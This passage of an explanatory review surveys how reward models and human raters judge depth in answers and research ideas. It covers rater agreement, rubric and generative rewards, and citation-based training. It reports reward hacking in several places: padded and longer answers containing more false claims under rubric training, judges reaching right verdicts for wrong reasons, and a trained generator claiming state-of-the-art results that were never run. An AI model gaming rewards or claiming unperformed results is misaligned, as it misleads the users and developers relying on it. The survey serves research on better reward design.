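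They tested their raters' agreement on 52 objections. Four people rated all of them and two more rated some, without seeing each other's ratings. The raters then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their differences. They were told to change a rating only because of the arguments, never just because others disagreed. On a measure that combines the dimensions, each person's ratings differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before discussion and 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.17.

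In one case, raters who disagreed about whether an objection's conclusion was right came to agree closely on how strong the objection was. Only three large disagreements remained. One was over an objection to the claim that a lack of money or ability never makes a person less free. According to the objection, someone born without legs is just as unfree to walk as someone whose government removes their legs at birth. Raters' overall scores for it ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the comparison.

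A research proposal is more like a conclusion than an objection. A rater can usually check an objection to a position against the text, but to rate a proposal, a researcher has to predict the result of work that nobody has done, then weigh its importance against its chance of success. These two judgments were the main sources of disagreement in TASTE.

But the projects differ in other ways that could explain much of the gap. The main LMCA raters were close collaborators who had written the rubric and discussed it at length, whereas TASTE recruited its ten researchers for the study. LMCA also includes both plainly worthless and decisive objections, while one system wrote and filtered all of TASTE's proposals.

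Raters agree more when the texts vary more in quality, even if the raters are no better. Suppose every rater's score contains random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the true quality of the texts has a standard deviation of 0.3, two raters' scores will have a correlation of 0.69. If the standard deviation of quality is 0.1 instead, the correlation falls to 0.20. The same experts would have to rate arguments and proposals with a similar spread of quality to show whether arguments are really easier to rate.

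Models also seem to find arguments easier to judge than proposals. On the 2025 version of LMCA, GPT-5 misordered about 23% of pairs of objections to the same position, weighting each pair by the gap between its human ratings. This figure follows from GPT-5's average penalty of 0.080, since a random judge, which is wrong half the time, had a penalty of 0.173. Much newer models did worse on TASTE, but its proposals all came from a single system, so the models couldn't use differences in authorship to judge them.

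### Comparisons or checklists?

The way developers ask experts for judgements also affects the judgements they get. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* with 51 practising lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience. The lawyers evaluated answers to 30 legal tasks, such as analysing a court order or drafting advice to a client. For some tasks, they scored each answer with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. For others, they compared two answers and chose the better one.

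Yang and colleagues needed answers of known quality to test the methods without assuming that either was right. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write excellent, good and intermediate answers, using instructions that varied six qualities together, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. The levels therefore reflect how well the model was told to write, and a lawyer might rate the answers differently.

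| | Comparing two answers | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| How often the higher-level answer came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, pooling all judgements on a task | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Comparisons were faster and closer to the intended order. The first two rows look very different because pooling turns a weak preference into a reliable ranking. Each pair of levels on a task had about 17 comparisons. If each comparison has a 67% chance of favouring the better answer, the majority will favour it about 93% of the time.

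However, pooling makes a shared bias just as reliable, and the higher-level answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated the lower-level answers in 300 pairs to reverse which answer was longer, then had lawyers judge the pairs again. They estimate that about 66% of the original above-chance preference for higher-level answers was associated with length. Without that portion, the 66.9% in the table would fall to roughly 56%.

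The estimate assumes that extra length helps an answer as much as brevity hurts it. Yang and colleagues also caution that length may not be a bias here, since careful legal analysis has to cover exceptions and competing readings. But experts were supposed to resolve this confusion between depth and length. At 56%, the lawyers' choices would match the intended order only slightly better than the rubric scores did, and length may have influenced those scores too.

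The rubrics failed for a different reason. They awarded points for specific elements, and answers of different levels received the same score in about three-quarters of comparisons on a single criterion. An excellent answer and an intermediate one may both mention a clause, although only the excellent one explains what follows from it. With LMCA's rubric, experts rate how much damage an objection does instead of checking it against a list of points. They still have to make the hard judgement themselves, but the rubric at least directs their attention to it.

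Agreement among the lawyers was also modest. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others in 66.2% of cases, although they usually saw different answers written at the same levels. The work took 242 hours, which Yang and colleagues value at about $48,500, or $16 per judgement. Reward models usually train on tens of thousands of comparisons or more, so developers with a limited budget must choose between many quick judgements and fewer careful ones.

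### Is checking easier than producing?

Preference training assumes that people can recognise a better answer more easily than they can write one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questioned how far this applies to conceptual work in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He argues that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, is easier to evaluate when it is empirical, because people can run experiments and test predictions. Conceptual research relies more on argument, so people may be unable to tell when an AI system has done it badly. Carlsmith also hopes that progress in empirical research will provide better ways to evaluate conceptual research.

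OpenAI's alignment team had been more optimistic in 2022, when it wrote that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, especially with help from AI. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, disputed this line of thought later that year in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, arguing that checking work isn't always easier than producing it. For example, a programmer can write a complicated program in an afternoon, but a reviewer may need weeks to establish that it has no hidden flaw.

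Long arguments can have the same problem. Cooper and colleagues cite Beth Barnes's work on debates between AI systems, which describes obfuscated arguments, where the conclusion is wrong but nobody can find the faulty step. Cooper and colleagues included the clarity rating partly for this reason. It lets an expert mark down an objection whose meaning they can't determine, but even a clear argument may have more steps than anyone can check.

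The two datasets don't fit neatly with the division between empirical and conceptual work, because experts agreed less about TASTE's proposals for empirical research than LMCA's raters did about philosophy. Experimental results help people evaluate research, but a proposal is written before those results exist. Agreement seems to depend on whether raters have what they need to judge the text. Some researchers therefore wait for results instead of asking experts. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) uses the outcomes of experiments, and *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the papers that other researchers go on to publish.

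Labels can be useful for training without settling philosophical disputes. The Aunt Dahlia example shows that experts can prefer the better of two arguments for reasons other than length or style. Cooper and colleagues have found that a language model can rate newly written objections fairly accurately when given the rubric and three rated objections to the same position. Training another model to get high ratings would be a harder test of the rater, because that model might learn to write objections whose flaws the rater tends to miss.

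## Do reward models that reason or follow rubrics judge substance better?

Better labels can improve a reward model, and using them differently might too. Generative reward models write out criteria and reasons before they score an answer. With rubric rewards, a judge checks the answer against a prepared list of criteria. Both approaches have improved results on some tasks, and both make a reward model more likely to judge an answer by its argument rather than its length. But a generative model usually learns from the same preferences as a scalar one, and a rubric rewards only what its items mention.

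### How a generative reward model learns

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model with 27 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model reads a prompt and one or more answers, writes principles for judging those particular answers, applies them in a written critique, and scores each answer from 1 to 10.

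Training has two stages. First, a language model judges the same answers several times. The developers discard judgements that disagree with the label, along with prompts so easy that every judgement was right, and fine-tune the model on the rest. For some judgements they reveal the preferred answer in advance, which sometimes produced critiques that skipped the reasoning. The second stage is reinforcement learning with a simple rule for comparisons:

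`reward = +1 if the answer labelled best gets the highest score, otherwise −1`

Under this rule, training reinforces the principles and the critique only when they lead to the verdict in the label, regardless of their quality.

The hypothetical raters from earlier choose a deep, short answer over a shallow, long one 35% of the time. On such pairs, a judge that correctly explains which answer is deeper and then picks it gets an average reward of 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.3. A judge that picks the long answer gets +0.3, so training pushes the model towards length however good its critiques are. When the two answers are equally long, the same raters choose the deeper one 60% of the time, so picking it gets an average reward of +0.2, while guessing gets 0. Reasoning can help a model learn from this weak preference for depth by helping it identify the deeper answer, but it can't make training reward a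 preference that the raters didn't show.

In DeepSeek's tests, reasoning had mixed effects. Its reasoning model, DeepSeek-GRM, averaged 69.9% across four benchmark sets, against 68.6% for a scalar model trained from the same starting model on compatible data. But the scalar model scored higher on the set that tests human preferences (68.3% against 64.7%) and on one with checkable answers (66.7% against 59.8%).

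The generative model gained more from repeated scoring because it can write new principles on each attempt, whereas a scalar model gives the same answer the same score every time. Adding up the scores from 32 attempts raised DeepSeek-GRM's average to 71.0%. Counting only the most promising half raised it to 72.8%, but this relied on a scalar model trained to predict which judgements would match the label.

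The choice of principles also matters. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged difficult chat answers no better with principles it had written itself (75.9% accuracy) than without any (76.1%). With principles that had already led to correct verdicts, its accuracy rose to 77.8%. Selecting those principles required knowing the correct verdicts, so some principles may have hinted at them.

Results for writing were also mixed on WritingPreferenceBench and LitBench. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted DeepSeek's method to creative writing and trained a language model against the resulting reward model. They report steadier improvement and less reward hacking than with a scalar reward model, which can lead a language model to append long justifications of how well its text meets the request. However, they also changed the training algorithm, and they tracked progress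 with another reward model.

They also used a scalar model to select about 10,000 training pairs from 30,000, keeping those where it scored the preferred text high and clearly above the other. If the scalar model undervalued a preferred text that was short but deep, they would probably have dropped that pair before the generative model could learn from it.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

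*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) tests whether judge models choose answers for the reasons people give. It uses HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert annotators explained their preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points and removed generic opinions. The judge model listed its five most important reasons and gave a verdict. Another language model compared the two lists, matching each reason with at most one on the other list. The resulting score, rationale consistency, is the average share of the annotator's reasons that the judge model also gave.

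Among 19 models, OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini reached similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one case, a user wanted advertisements for something called "Tips", with a limit of 100. The expert preferred answer B because answer A omitted the name, used hashtags and exceeded 100 characters, but also noted that B left out the idea of playing in advance. Both models chose B. o3 counted the characters and gave three of the expert's four points. o3-mini gave none of them and instead praised B's emoji and clear labels. It also credited B for a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, without checking whether they were.

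The paper calls this "deceptive alignment", although a model can give poor reasons without intending to deceive. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the annotators' reasons, but 100% is not a realistic target because a second expert would not list exactly the same reasons.

When a reward model picks the better of two answers, that is only weak evidence that it reasoned well, because guessing succeeds half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models often chose the preferred answer while giving a flawed critique, but very rarely solved a math problem through invalid reasoning.

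Training on verdicts alone can make the reasons worse. Wang and colleagues compared it with a reward that multiplies a score for matching the annotator's reasons by 1 if the verdict is right and by 0 if it is wrong:

| | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, general tasks | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 24% | 17% | 25% |
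| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it with the other | 18% | 62% | under 0.1% |

When a 30-billion-parameter judge was rewarded for both its verdicts and its reasons, its accuracy rose from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions. A language model trained against that judge scored 69% on a creative-writing benchmark, compared with 62% for one trained against a judge rewarded only for its verdicts. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge's verdicts no longer followed from its reasons.

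These gains came from the information that annotators' reasons add to their choices. If annotators explained what made an answer deep, training could reward a judge for noticing it. But the reasons in the advertising example concern instructions, not depth. GPT-5 would probably have removed a remark such as "B is more insightful" unless the annotator had said what the insight was. A model that lists the annotator's reasons may still have picked its winner for different reasons.

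### More criteria or sounder judgements?

A judge can use extra reasoning to consider more criteria (breadth) or to check each one more thoroughly (depth). Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, compare the two in a system called Mix-GRM. For breadth, they combine several independent judgements of the same pair of answers, remove duplicate criteria and drop the rarest. For depth, meaning depth of the judge's reasoning rather than of the answers, the judge first solves the task itself, then uses its solution to assess the answers on at most about three criteria.

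They trained judges with 8 billion parameters on each style and on a mixture, which used breadth for examples about preference and depth for examples about correctness. These are the average accuracies over five benchmarks, before and after reinforcement learning on verdicts:

| Judge's reasoning | Preference, before | Preference, after | Correctness, before | Correctness, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
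| Unstructured | 68.2% | 68.9% | 72.2% | 76.4% |
| Breadth only | 69.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% | 71.5% |
| Depth only | 65.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% | 77.7% |
| Mixture | 70.0% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 78.7% |

Two cases illustrate the difference. When a user asked in Japanese whether Afghanistan was a puppet of Pakistan, the breadth judge flagged that one of the answers was in English, while the depth judge analysed the history and missed the language mismatch. On a chemistry question, the depth judge worked out the correct reaction, but the breadth judge chose a longer, wrong answer because that answer analysed more of the options.

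Zhang and colleagues conclude that breadth is better for judging preferences and depth for judging correctness. The results before reinforcement learning fit this conclusion, but afterwards the depth-only judge matched the breadth-only one on preferences and beat it by six points on correctness. The mixed judge remained the best at both, and used the style intended for the task 95% of the time, up from 73%.

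Judging an explanation can require both depth and breadth. A judge that first works out why mirrors seem to swap left and right should notice that the law of reflection can't explain it, but one that goes through accuracy, clarity, terminology and completeness might well prefer Answer A. Open-ended questions usually come with preference labels, and Mix-GRM learns to judge those by breadth. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this specialisation may make their judge too rigid for tasks such as research reports, which require sound logic as well as good writing.

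### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric can give a reward model information that preference labels lack. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model read a reference answer to each prompt and write between 7 and 20 criteria. It marked each as essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). A judge then decides whether an answer meets each criterion:

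`reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)`

In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and chooses a score from 1 to 10. This usually worked better than adding up fixed weights.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with these rewards and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. On 1,000 held-out conversations, the model scored 23.9% when trained on a judge's ordinary 1-to-10 ratings. Giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and a rubric written without a reference answer did about as well (32.0%). A rubric based on the reference answer reached 35.9%, slightly above the doctors' own rubrics at 34.8%. Much of the benefit therefore came from telling the judge what a good answer contains. HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, which may favour this kind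 of training, but the method improved results on multiple-choice science questions too.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* by Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) comes closer to rewarding insight. A language model extracted an insight from each of thousands of machine-learning papers, then described the problem the insight had solved and listed criteria for a good research plan. Another model selected the ten best criteria as the rubric. The model being trained was given only the problem and wrote a plan, which a copy of its original version graded with the rubric. The copy could credit a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as giving a specific solution and a good justification.

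In a 225-hour study, machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the problems, judging them sounder and more likely to lead to good results. Because experts judged the plans, this is good evidence that training with rubrics can make a model's output somewhat more substantive. The experts also approved 84% of the rubric items.

But each rubric came from one paper's solution, so a plan built on a different good idea could lose points. Goel and colleagues left judgements of novelty and scientific value to people. They also had to limit plan length, which had grown sharply in early experiments.

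### Rewarding what an answer contains

Rewarding coverage predictably leads to longer plans. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) classified 12,956 rubric criteria for medical and scientific questions. Criteria that reward including particular content carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about correctness or things to avoid carried 8.6%. A rubric's author can list facts that should appear, but can't list every way an answer might ramble or mislead.

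The researchers trained a small language model against such rubrics and compared its medical answers with the original model's. Three leading models, acting as judges, preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.1 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9. The answers became much longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that the link to the balance of the criteria is a correlation, and no people judged the overall quality of the answers.

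Those results came from training with an accurate grader. A weaker grader also credited answers for criteria they didn't meet. By the end of training on medical questions, the three judges unanimously rejected 65% of the criteria it had newly credited, up from 39% at the start. In about a sixth of all such errors, including the stronger grader's, the answer made the main claim but lacked the required reason, contrast or qualification. This is a serious mistake when judging depth, because the reason is often what separates a deep answer from a shallow one.

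In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare coverage to a search engine's recall, the share of relevant material it finds. They add precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are correct and necessary. To decide which sentences are necessary, they give each criterion one unit of credit and divide it equally among the sentences that address it. Repetition therefore earns no extra credit, and sentences with too little credit count as unnecessary. The reward, FORK, is the harmonic mean of coverage and precision, so a high value for one can't make up for a very low value for the other.

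| Reward used in training | Coverage | Precision | Preferred to the original model | Length relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Rubric only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Rubric plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

The two general criteria required every part of an answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. Adding them to each rubric barely helped, but checking the same qualities sentence by sentence helped a lot. A single rubric item such as "the answer is insightful" might be just as ineffective. Gunjal and colleagues likewise found that a fixed list of general criteria did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

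FORK still depends on which criteria the rubric's author thought of. A sentence that addresses none of them gets no credit and counts as unnecessary, even if it contains the best idea in the answer.

### Turning "is insightful" into a checklist

Someone who already understands the answer to the mirror question could replace "is insightful" with the items below, using the weights from Gunjal and colleagues. Answers A and B appeared earlier. Answer C is a list of facts: "A mirror reverses front and back. We compare the image with ourselves turned round. The law of reflection treats all directions alike. A mirror on the floor shows an upside-down image. The image is virtual."

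| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a mirror reverses front and back | 1.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Says that we compare the image with ourselves turned round | 1.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Says that the law of reflection treats all directions alike | 0.7 | No | No | Yes |
| Describes a case with a different result | 0.7 | No | No | Yes |
| Avoids offering a name as an explanation | 0.9 | No | Yes | Yes |
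| Mentions the virtual image | 0.3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.07** | **0.63** | **1.00** |

The rubric easily separates Answer B from Answer A, which a hurried rater might not do. But it gives full marks to Answer C, which never explains how its facts fit together. In particular, C leaves out that turning around swaps left and right but not up and down. Another item could require this step, but a language model could learn to state it without connecting it to the other facts, and a lenient grader might accept a vague version. The lawyers' rubrics in JudgmentBench had a similar weakness, often giving the same credit to answers of different quality.

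The checklist also requires its writer to know the insight in advance, so it can reward an answer for repeating that insight but may miss a better one. It can't measure whether a point is non-obvious to the reader.

Stricter scoring can stop extra details from making up for a missed main point, but it can also reject deep answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a rule that sets the content reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion. Suppose another answer said that we imagine turning round on our feet to match our reflection, and that if we imagined a half-somersault instead, the mirror would seem to swap up and down. This deep answer would get zero because it doesn't mention front and back, while Answer C would keep its full score.

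Developers can also revise rubrics during training. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that no longer distinguish between answers. Dynalize, described earlier, writes new penalties, and Baldo and colleagues instruct its model to return an empty list rather than penalise genuine quality. These updates can catch new kinds of padding, but whatever writes the criteria must still recognise depth. Lamparth and colleagues' warning against testing corrections only on a fixed set of answers also applies to generative and rubric-based rewards.

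### Can critiques and debates help human raters?

If raters noticed depth more often, reward models would have a better signal to learn from. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI found that giving people critiques written by a language model helped them notice about 50% more flaws in summaries.

Debate can help people reach correct answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024), people answered questions about stories they couldn't read. Those who saw two language models argue for opposing answers, with quotations from the story, were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. The quotations also gave people information, so the arguments may account for only part of the gain.

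Both experiments used tasks with flaws to find or a correct answer to reach, so neither shows whether critiques or debates would lead raters to choose the deeper of two correct answers.

Sometimes an answer lacks depth because of an error that a critique can point out. A rater who likes Answer A could read in a critique that the law of reflection applies equally to up and down, check this in a few seconds and change their mind. Critiques should help less when neither explanation fails and raters have to decide which point matters more. Discussion alone did not resolve such disagreements in TASTE. Critiques can also mislead raters, since language models sometimes invent flaws or defend a bad answer persuasively.

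Developers can instead ask raters to write down their reasons. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this encouraged annotators to consider the context and trade-offs more carefully. It also lets raters who notice depth record what they saw, which they can't do when they only choose between two answers.

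## Can later results, such as citations or experiments, stand in for a judge of depth?

Developers could wait to see what comes of two research ideas and label the more successful one as preferred, rather than asking raters to guess. If deep work tends to succeed more often than work that only sounds deep, a reward model trained on these labels might learn to favour depth without anyone having to judge it. But work also succeeds for other reasons, and the reward model still has to predict success from a text.

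### Learning from citations

Citations are the easiest record to obtain of what became of a piece of research. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used the citation counts of 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review). They paired papers from the same subfield and period and labelled the one with more citations as preferred. The preferred paper had to lead by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

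They trained a generative reward model called Scientific Judge on these pairs. It reads both titles and abstracts and predicts which paper has more citations. During training, it receives a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. In one example, it chose a paper on a new training algorithm over one on a method for producing training data, on the grounds that such algorithms stay useful for longer.

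In the tests, the judge read each pair twice, with the order reversed, and had to be right both times. Guessing afresh each time would succeed in 25% of pairs. These are the results for the version with 30 billion parameters:

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| The same pairs, after training on computer science only | 1,000 | 69.7% | 76.4% |
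| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in news and social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The judge had not trained on any papers from 2025, so it must have learned something that carries over to new work. But the citation counts for those papers date from July 2026, when none had been out for more than 19 months, so the test measures early popularity better than lasting influence. The gain in biology is nine pairs and could easily be chance.

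GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the first test without special training, almost as high as Scientific Judge. It may have memorized some of the papers, but a strong language model evidently learns much of what predicts citations without such training.

Tong and colleagues then trained a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research. It reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes several follow-up ideas, each as a new title and abstract. A smaller version of Scientific Judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

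GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on which ideas had the higher potential impact. Across 200 source papers, they preferred the larger trained model's idea to the original model's 81.5% of the time. They still preferred the trained model's idea 73.0% of the time when the reward came from a judge that had not been trained on citations, so most of the improvement did not depend on citations.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that nobody carried out the ideas and no people rated them. The three voting models had no part in the training, so the evaluation isn't strictly circular. But if untrained language models can predict citations from abstracts about as well as Scientific Judge can, they probably respond to many of the same features as it does. Both would then favor an idea written to resemble a highly cited abstract, whether or not the idea would work.

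### Depth, fashion and fame

Researchers cite a paper for many reasons besides its depth. It may provide a widely used dataset, address a fashionable topic or come from a famous laboratory. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) says that citations can also reflect existing biases in a research community and the dominance of one approach.

Tong and colleagues checked for some of these influences. In 541 pairs, both papers had the same computer scientist among their authors and came from the same subfield and quarter of the year. In another 245 pairs, the two texts covered similar topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points on both sets, so the judge had learned more than which authors or broad topics attract citations.

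These checks don't rule out fashion within a topic or the effect of a well-written abstract. The judge also predicts attention in news and social media, which Tong and colleagues present as evidence that scientific judgement transfers, but a judge that had mainly learned what catches people's interest would show the same result.

Abstracts also usually report results, which nobody knows when choosing what to work on. *TastyBench* removed the results by having a language model reduce each abstract to its core idea. It used 38 papers on training language models to reason, ranked by how quickly each gained citations in its first 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 compared the ideas in pairs, and all three predicted the ranking poorly, even when told that only citations mattered. When Gemini 2.5 Pro instead read the papers' introductions and methods, which often discuss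 the results, the correlation between its ranking and the citation ranking rose to 0.525.

This suggests that some of the success at predicting citations comes from reading how the work turned out. But *TastyBench* was also harder in other ways. All its papers covered a narrow subject and had at least 20 citations, whereas the two papers in each of Tong and colleagues' main test pairs differed by at least 32 citations. The *TastyBench* sample was also small, and no human experts attempted the task. *TastyBench* calls its own measure flawed, because rapid citation may reflect access to computing power or the authors' prestige, and because the sample includes only projects that succeeded well enough to be published.

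### Separating the idea from its results

Kale and colleagues argue that Tong's reward model could rely on surface cues such as the phrasing of results. In September 2026 they published an alternative that uses about 100,000 computer science papers. A language model extracted the research goal and proposed idea from each paper and left out the findings. The researchers then sorted the papers into five levels by citation rate, with the lowest for papers cited about once every three years or less and the highest for those cited 40 or more times a year.

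Their reward model, trained on part of this collection, predicted the right level for 48.0% of new papers, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5. Its prediction was within one level for 90.6%. A model trained to do so can therefore partly predict later citations from ideas without results.

Some of that information probably comes from the topic. The levels account for a paper's age but not its field, and each goal comes with only one idea, so a model could do well just by recognising which goals attract citations. Testing the model on the goals alone would show how much this matters. When the reward model is used to train a generator, it compares several ideas for the same goal, so the goal's popularity no longer helps. The 48.0% is weak evidence of how well it makes those comparisons.

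To reduce the circularity, Kale and colleagues trained the generator on papers that the reward model had not seen. They also gave the evaluating models a fixed point of comparison, the idea that researchers had actually pursued for the same goal. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 each decided whether the generated idea was impactful relative to the real one:

| Evaluator | Original model's ideas | Trained model's ideas |
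|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 19.9% |
| Majority of the three | 30.7% | 51.7% |

The trained model came out ahead with all three evaluators, but the share of its ideas rated impactful varied greatly between them. Kale and colleagues also calculate a score that gives more credit for success against a highly cited idea. The published scores are lower than their formula allows, so only the unweighted percentages are usable. Comparing against a real idea is better than having no reference point, but a language model still makes the judgement, and the ideas it judges have not been tested.

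In one of the paper's examples, the task was to propose a way to detect attempts to fool face-recognition systems. The trained model's proposal included the claim that its method achieves "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody had run it. The original model's proposal did not include such a claim. A single example can't show how common this is, but the reward model had learned from descriptions of successful papers, which may have kept some signs of success even after the results were removed.

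Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *TIGER* that a generator can earn rewards for polished descriptions and unsupported claims of completed experiments. Their reward models learn from individual researchers' ratings, not from later results. Another model rewrites each idea in neutral language before the reward models score it, and a separate judge penalises proposals that present expected outcomes as established facts. These precautions could also help with citation-based rewards.

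### Before and after the experiment

Carrying out an idea tests it more directly than counting its citations. Two linked studies did this with ideas for new ways to prompt language models. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers each wrote a proposal. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 rough ideas on each of seven topics, removed duplicates and used an LLM judge to choose the best. A language model then put all the proposals into the same style.

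Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the proposals came from. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.84. Their overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85) but hardly at all with its feasibility (0.10). The AI proposals were about a third longer, which may have raised their scores. These reviewers missed the copied "resonance" proposal that Gupta and Pruthi later identified.

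For the second study, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones. The organisers assigned ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. Researchers could adjust the details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about it. Then 58 reviewers, again unaware of the source, wrote 181 reviews. These are the average scores of the same 43 ideas:

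| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points on every measure. The human ideas lost 0.6 points on the overall score and hardly changed on the other measures. The differences between these drops were statistically significant, but the human ideas' final lead was not. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but not that they ended up worse than the human ideas.

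The first reviewers often assumed a method would work, which is part of the explanation. They were excited by one AI proposal's plan to have native speakers assess the model's answers. The researcher who carried it out used an LLM judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer called this a weakness. But six such changes can't explain the overall result, because leaving out those ideas did not alter it. Reviewers of the finished work also considered its performance, its experimental design and whether it had been compared with strong alternatives.

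The fall in novelty scores is more puzzling, since an experiment can't make an idea less new. The proposals may have made familiar methods look original, or disappointing results may have lowered reviewers' opinion of the whole project. Selection may also have contributed, because a judge that saw only the text picked the AI ideas as the best of a large pool, and this favours ideas that read well.

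In most cases, an idea's scores before the experiment were only weakly correlated with its scores afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting as proposals even tended to be rated less exciting as finished projects. Some of the weak correlation is due to noise in the ratings, since reviewers of the same proposals agreed only 56% of the time in the first study, compared with 50% by chance. A reward model trained on ratings of such proposals would probably learn little about which ones turn out well.

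Si and colleagues tested only prompting methods, with an AI system from 2024, so current models may do better. Their final scores are also reviewers' opinions, although the reviewers had results to examine. The method takes too much work to produce much training data, because the 43 projects alone took about 4,400 hours. To reduce this work, Si and colleagues suggest training a reward model on records of past experiments to predict whether a new idea will work.

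### Comparing proposals with the next year's papers

Researchers can also compare AI proposals with the work that a field later produces. For *IdeaTaste*, six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science, using literature published up to the end of 2025. An LLM judge then checked how often papers from January to August 2026 shared a proposal's problem, motivation, approach or research plan. The proposals matched the 2026 papers only about 18% as often as those papers matched one another. They shared a problem with a human paper much more often than they shared an approach.

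This measure rewards agreement with other researchers, so a deep idea that nobody else had would count as a failure. It can also reward weak proposals. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout matched the largest number of human ideas, but reviewers gave it the lowest quality ratings.

Those ratings came from eleven reviewers who read 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half 2026 papers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored lower than the papers by 4 points for presentation, 11 for soundness and 20 for expected success. For expected success, the gap was 26 points for proposals that matched no human paper, compared with 15 for those that did. The unmatched ideas therefore seemed to be weaker ones, not good ideas that the field had overlooked.

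The small gap in presentation and the large gap in expected success are consistent with the models being better at sounding like researchers than at planning research. But the comparison favoured the papers. Their ideas had already worked well enough to write up, whereas nobody had tried the proposals. The reviewers also labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, so some may have marked them down for that. Most of the models were small or inexpensive. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the stronger ones, scored higher than the papers for soundness and presentation but lower for expected success.

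### Measuring skill at experiments

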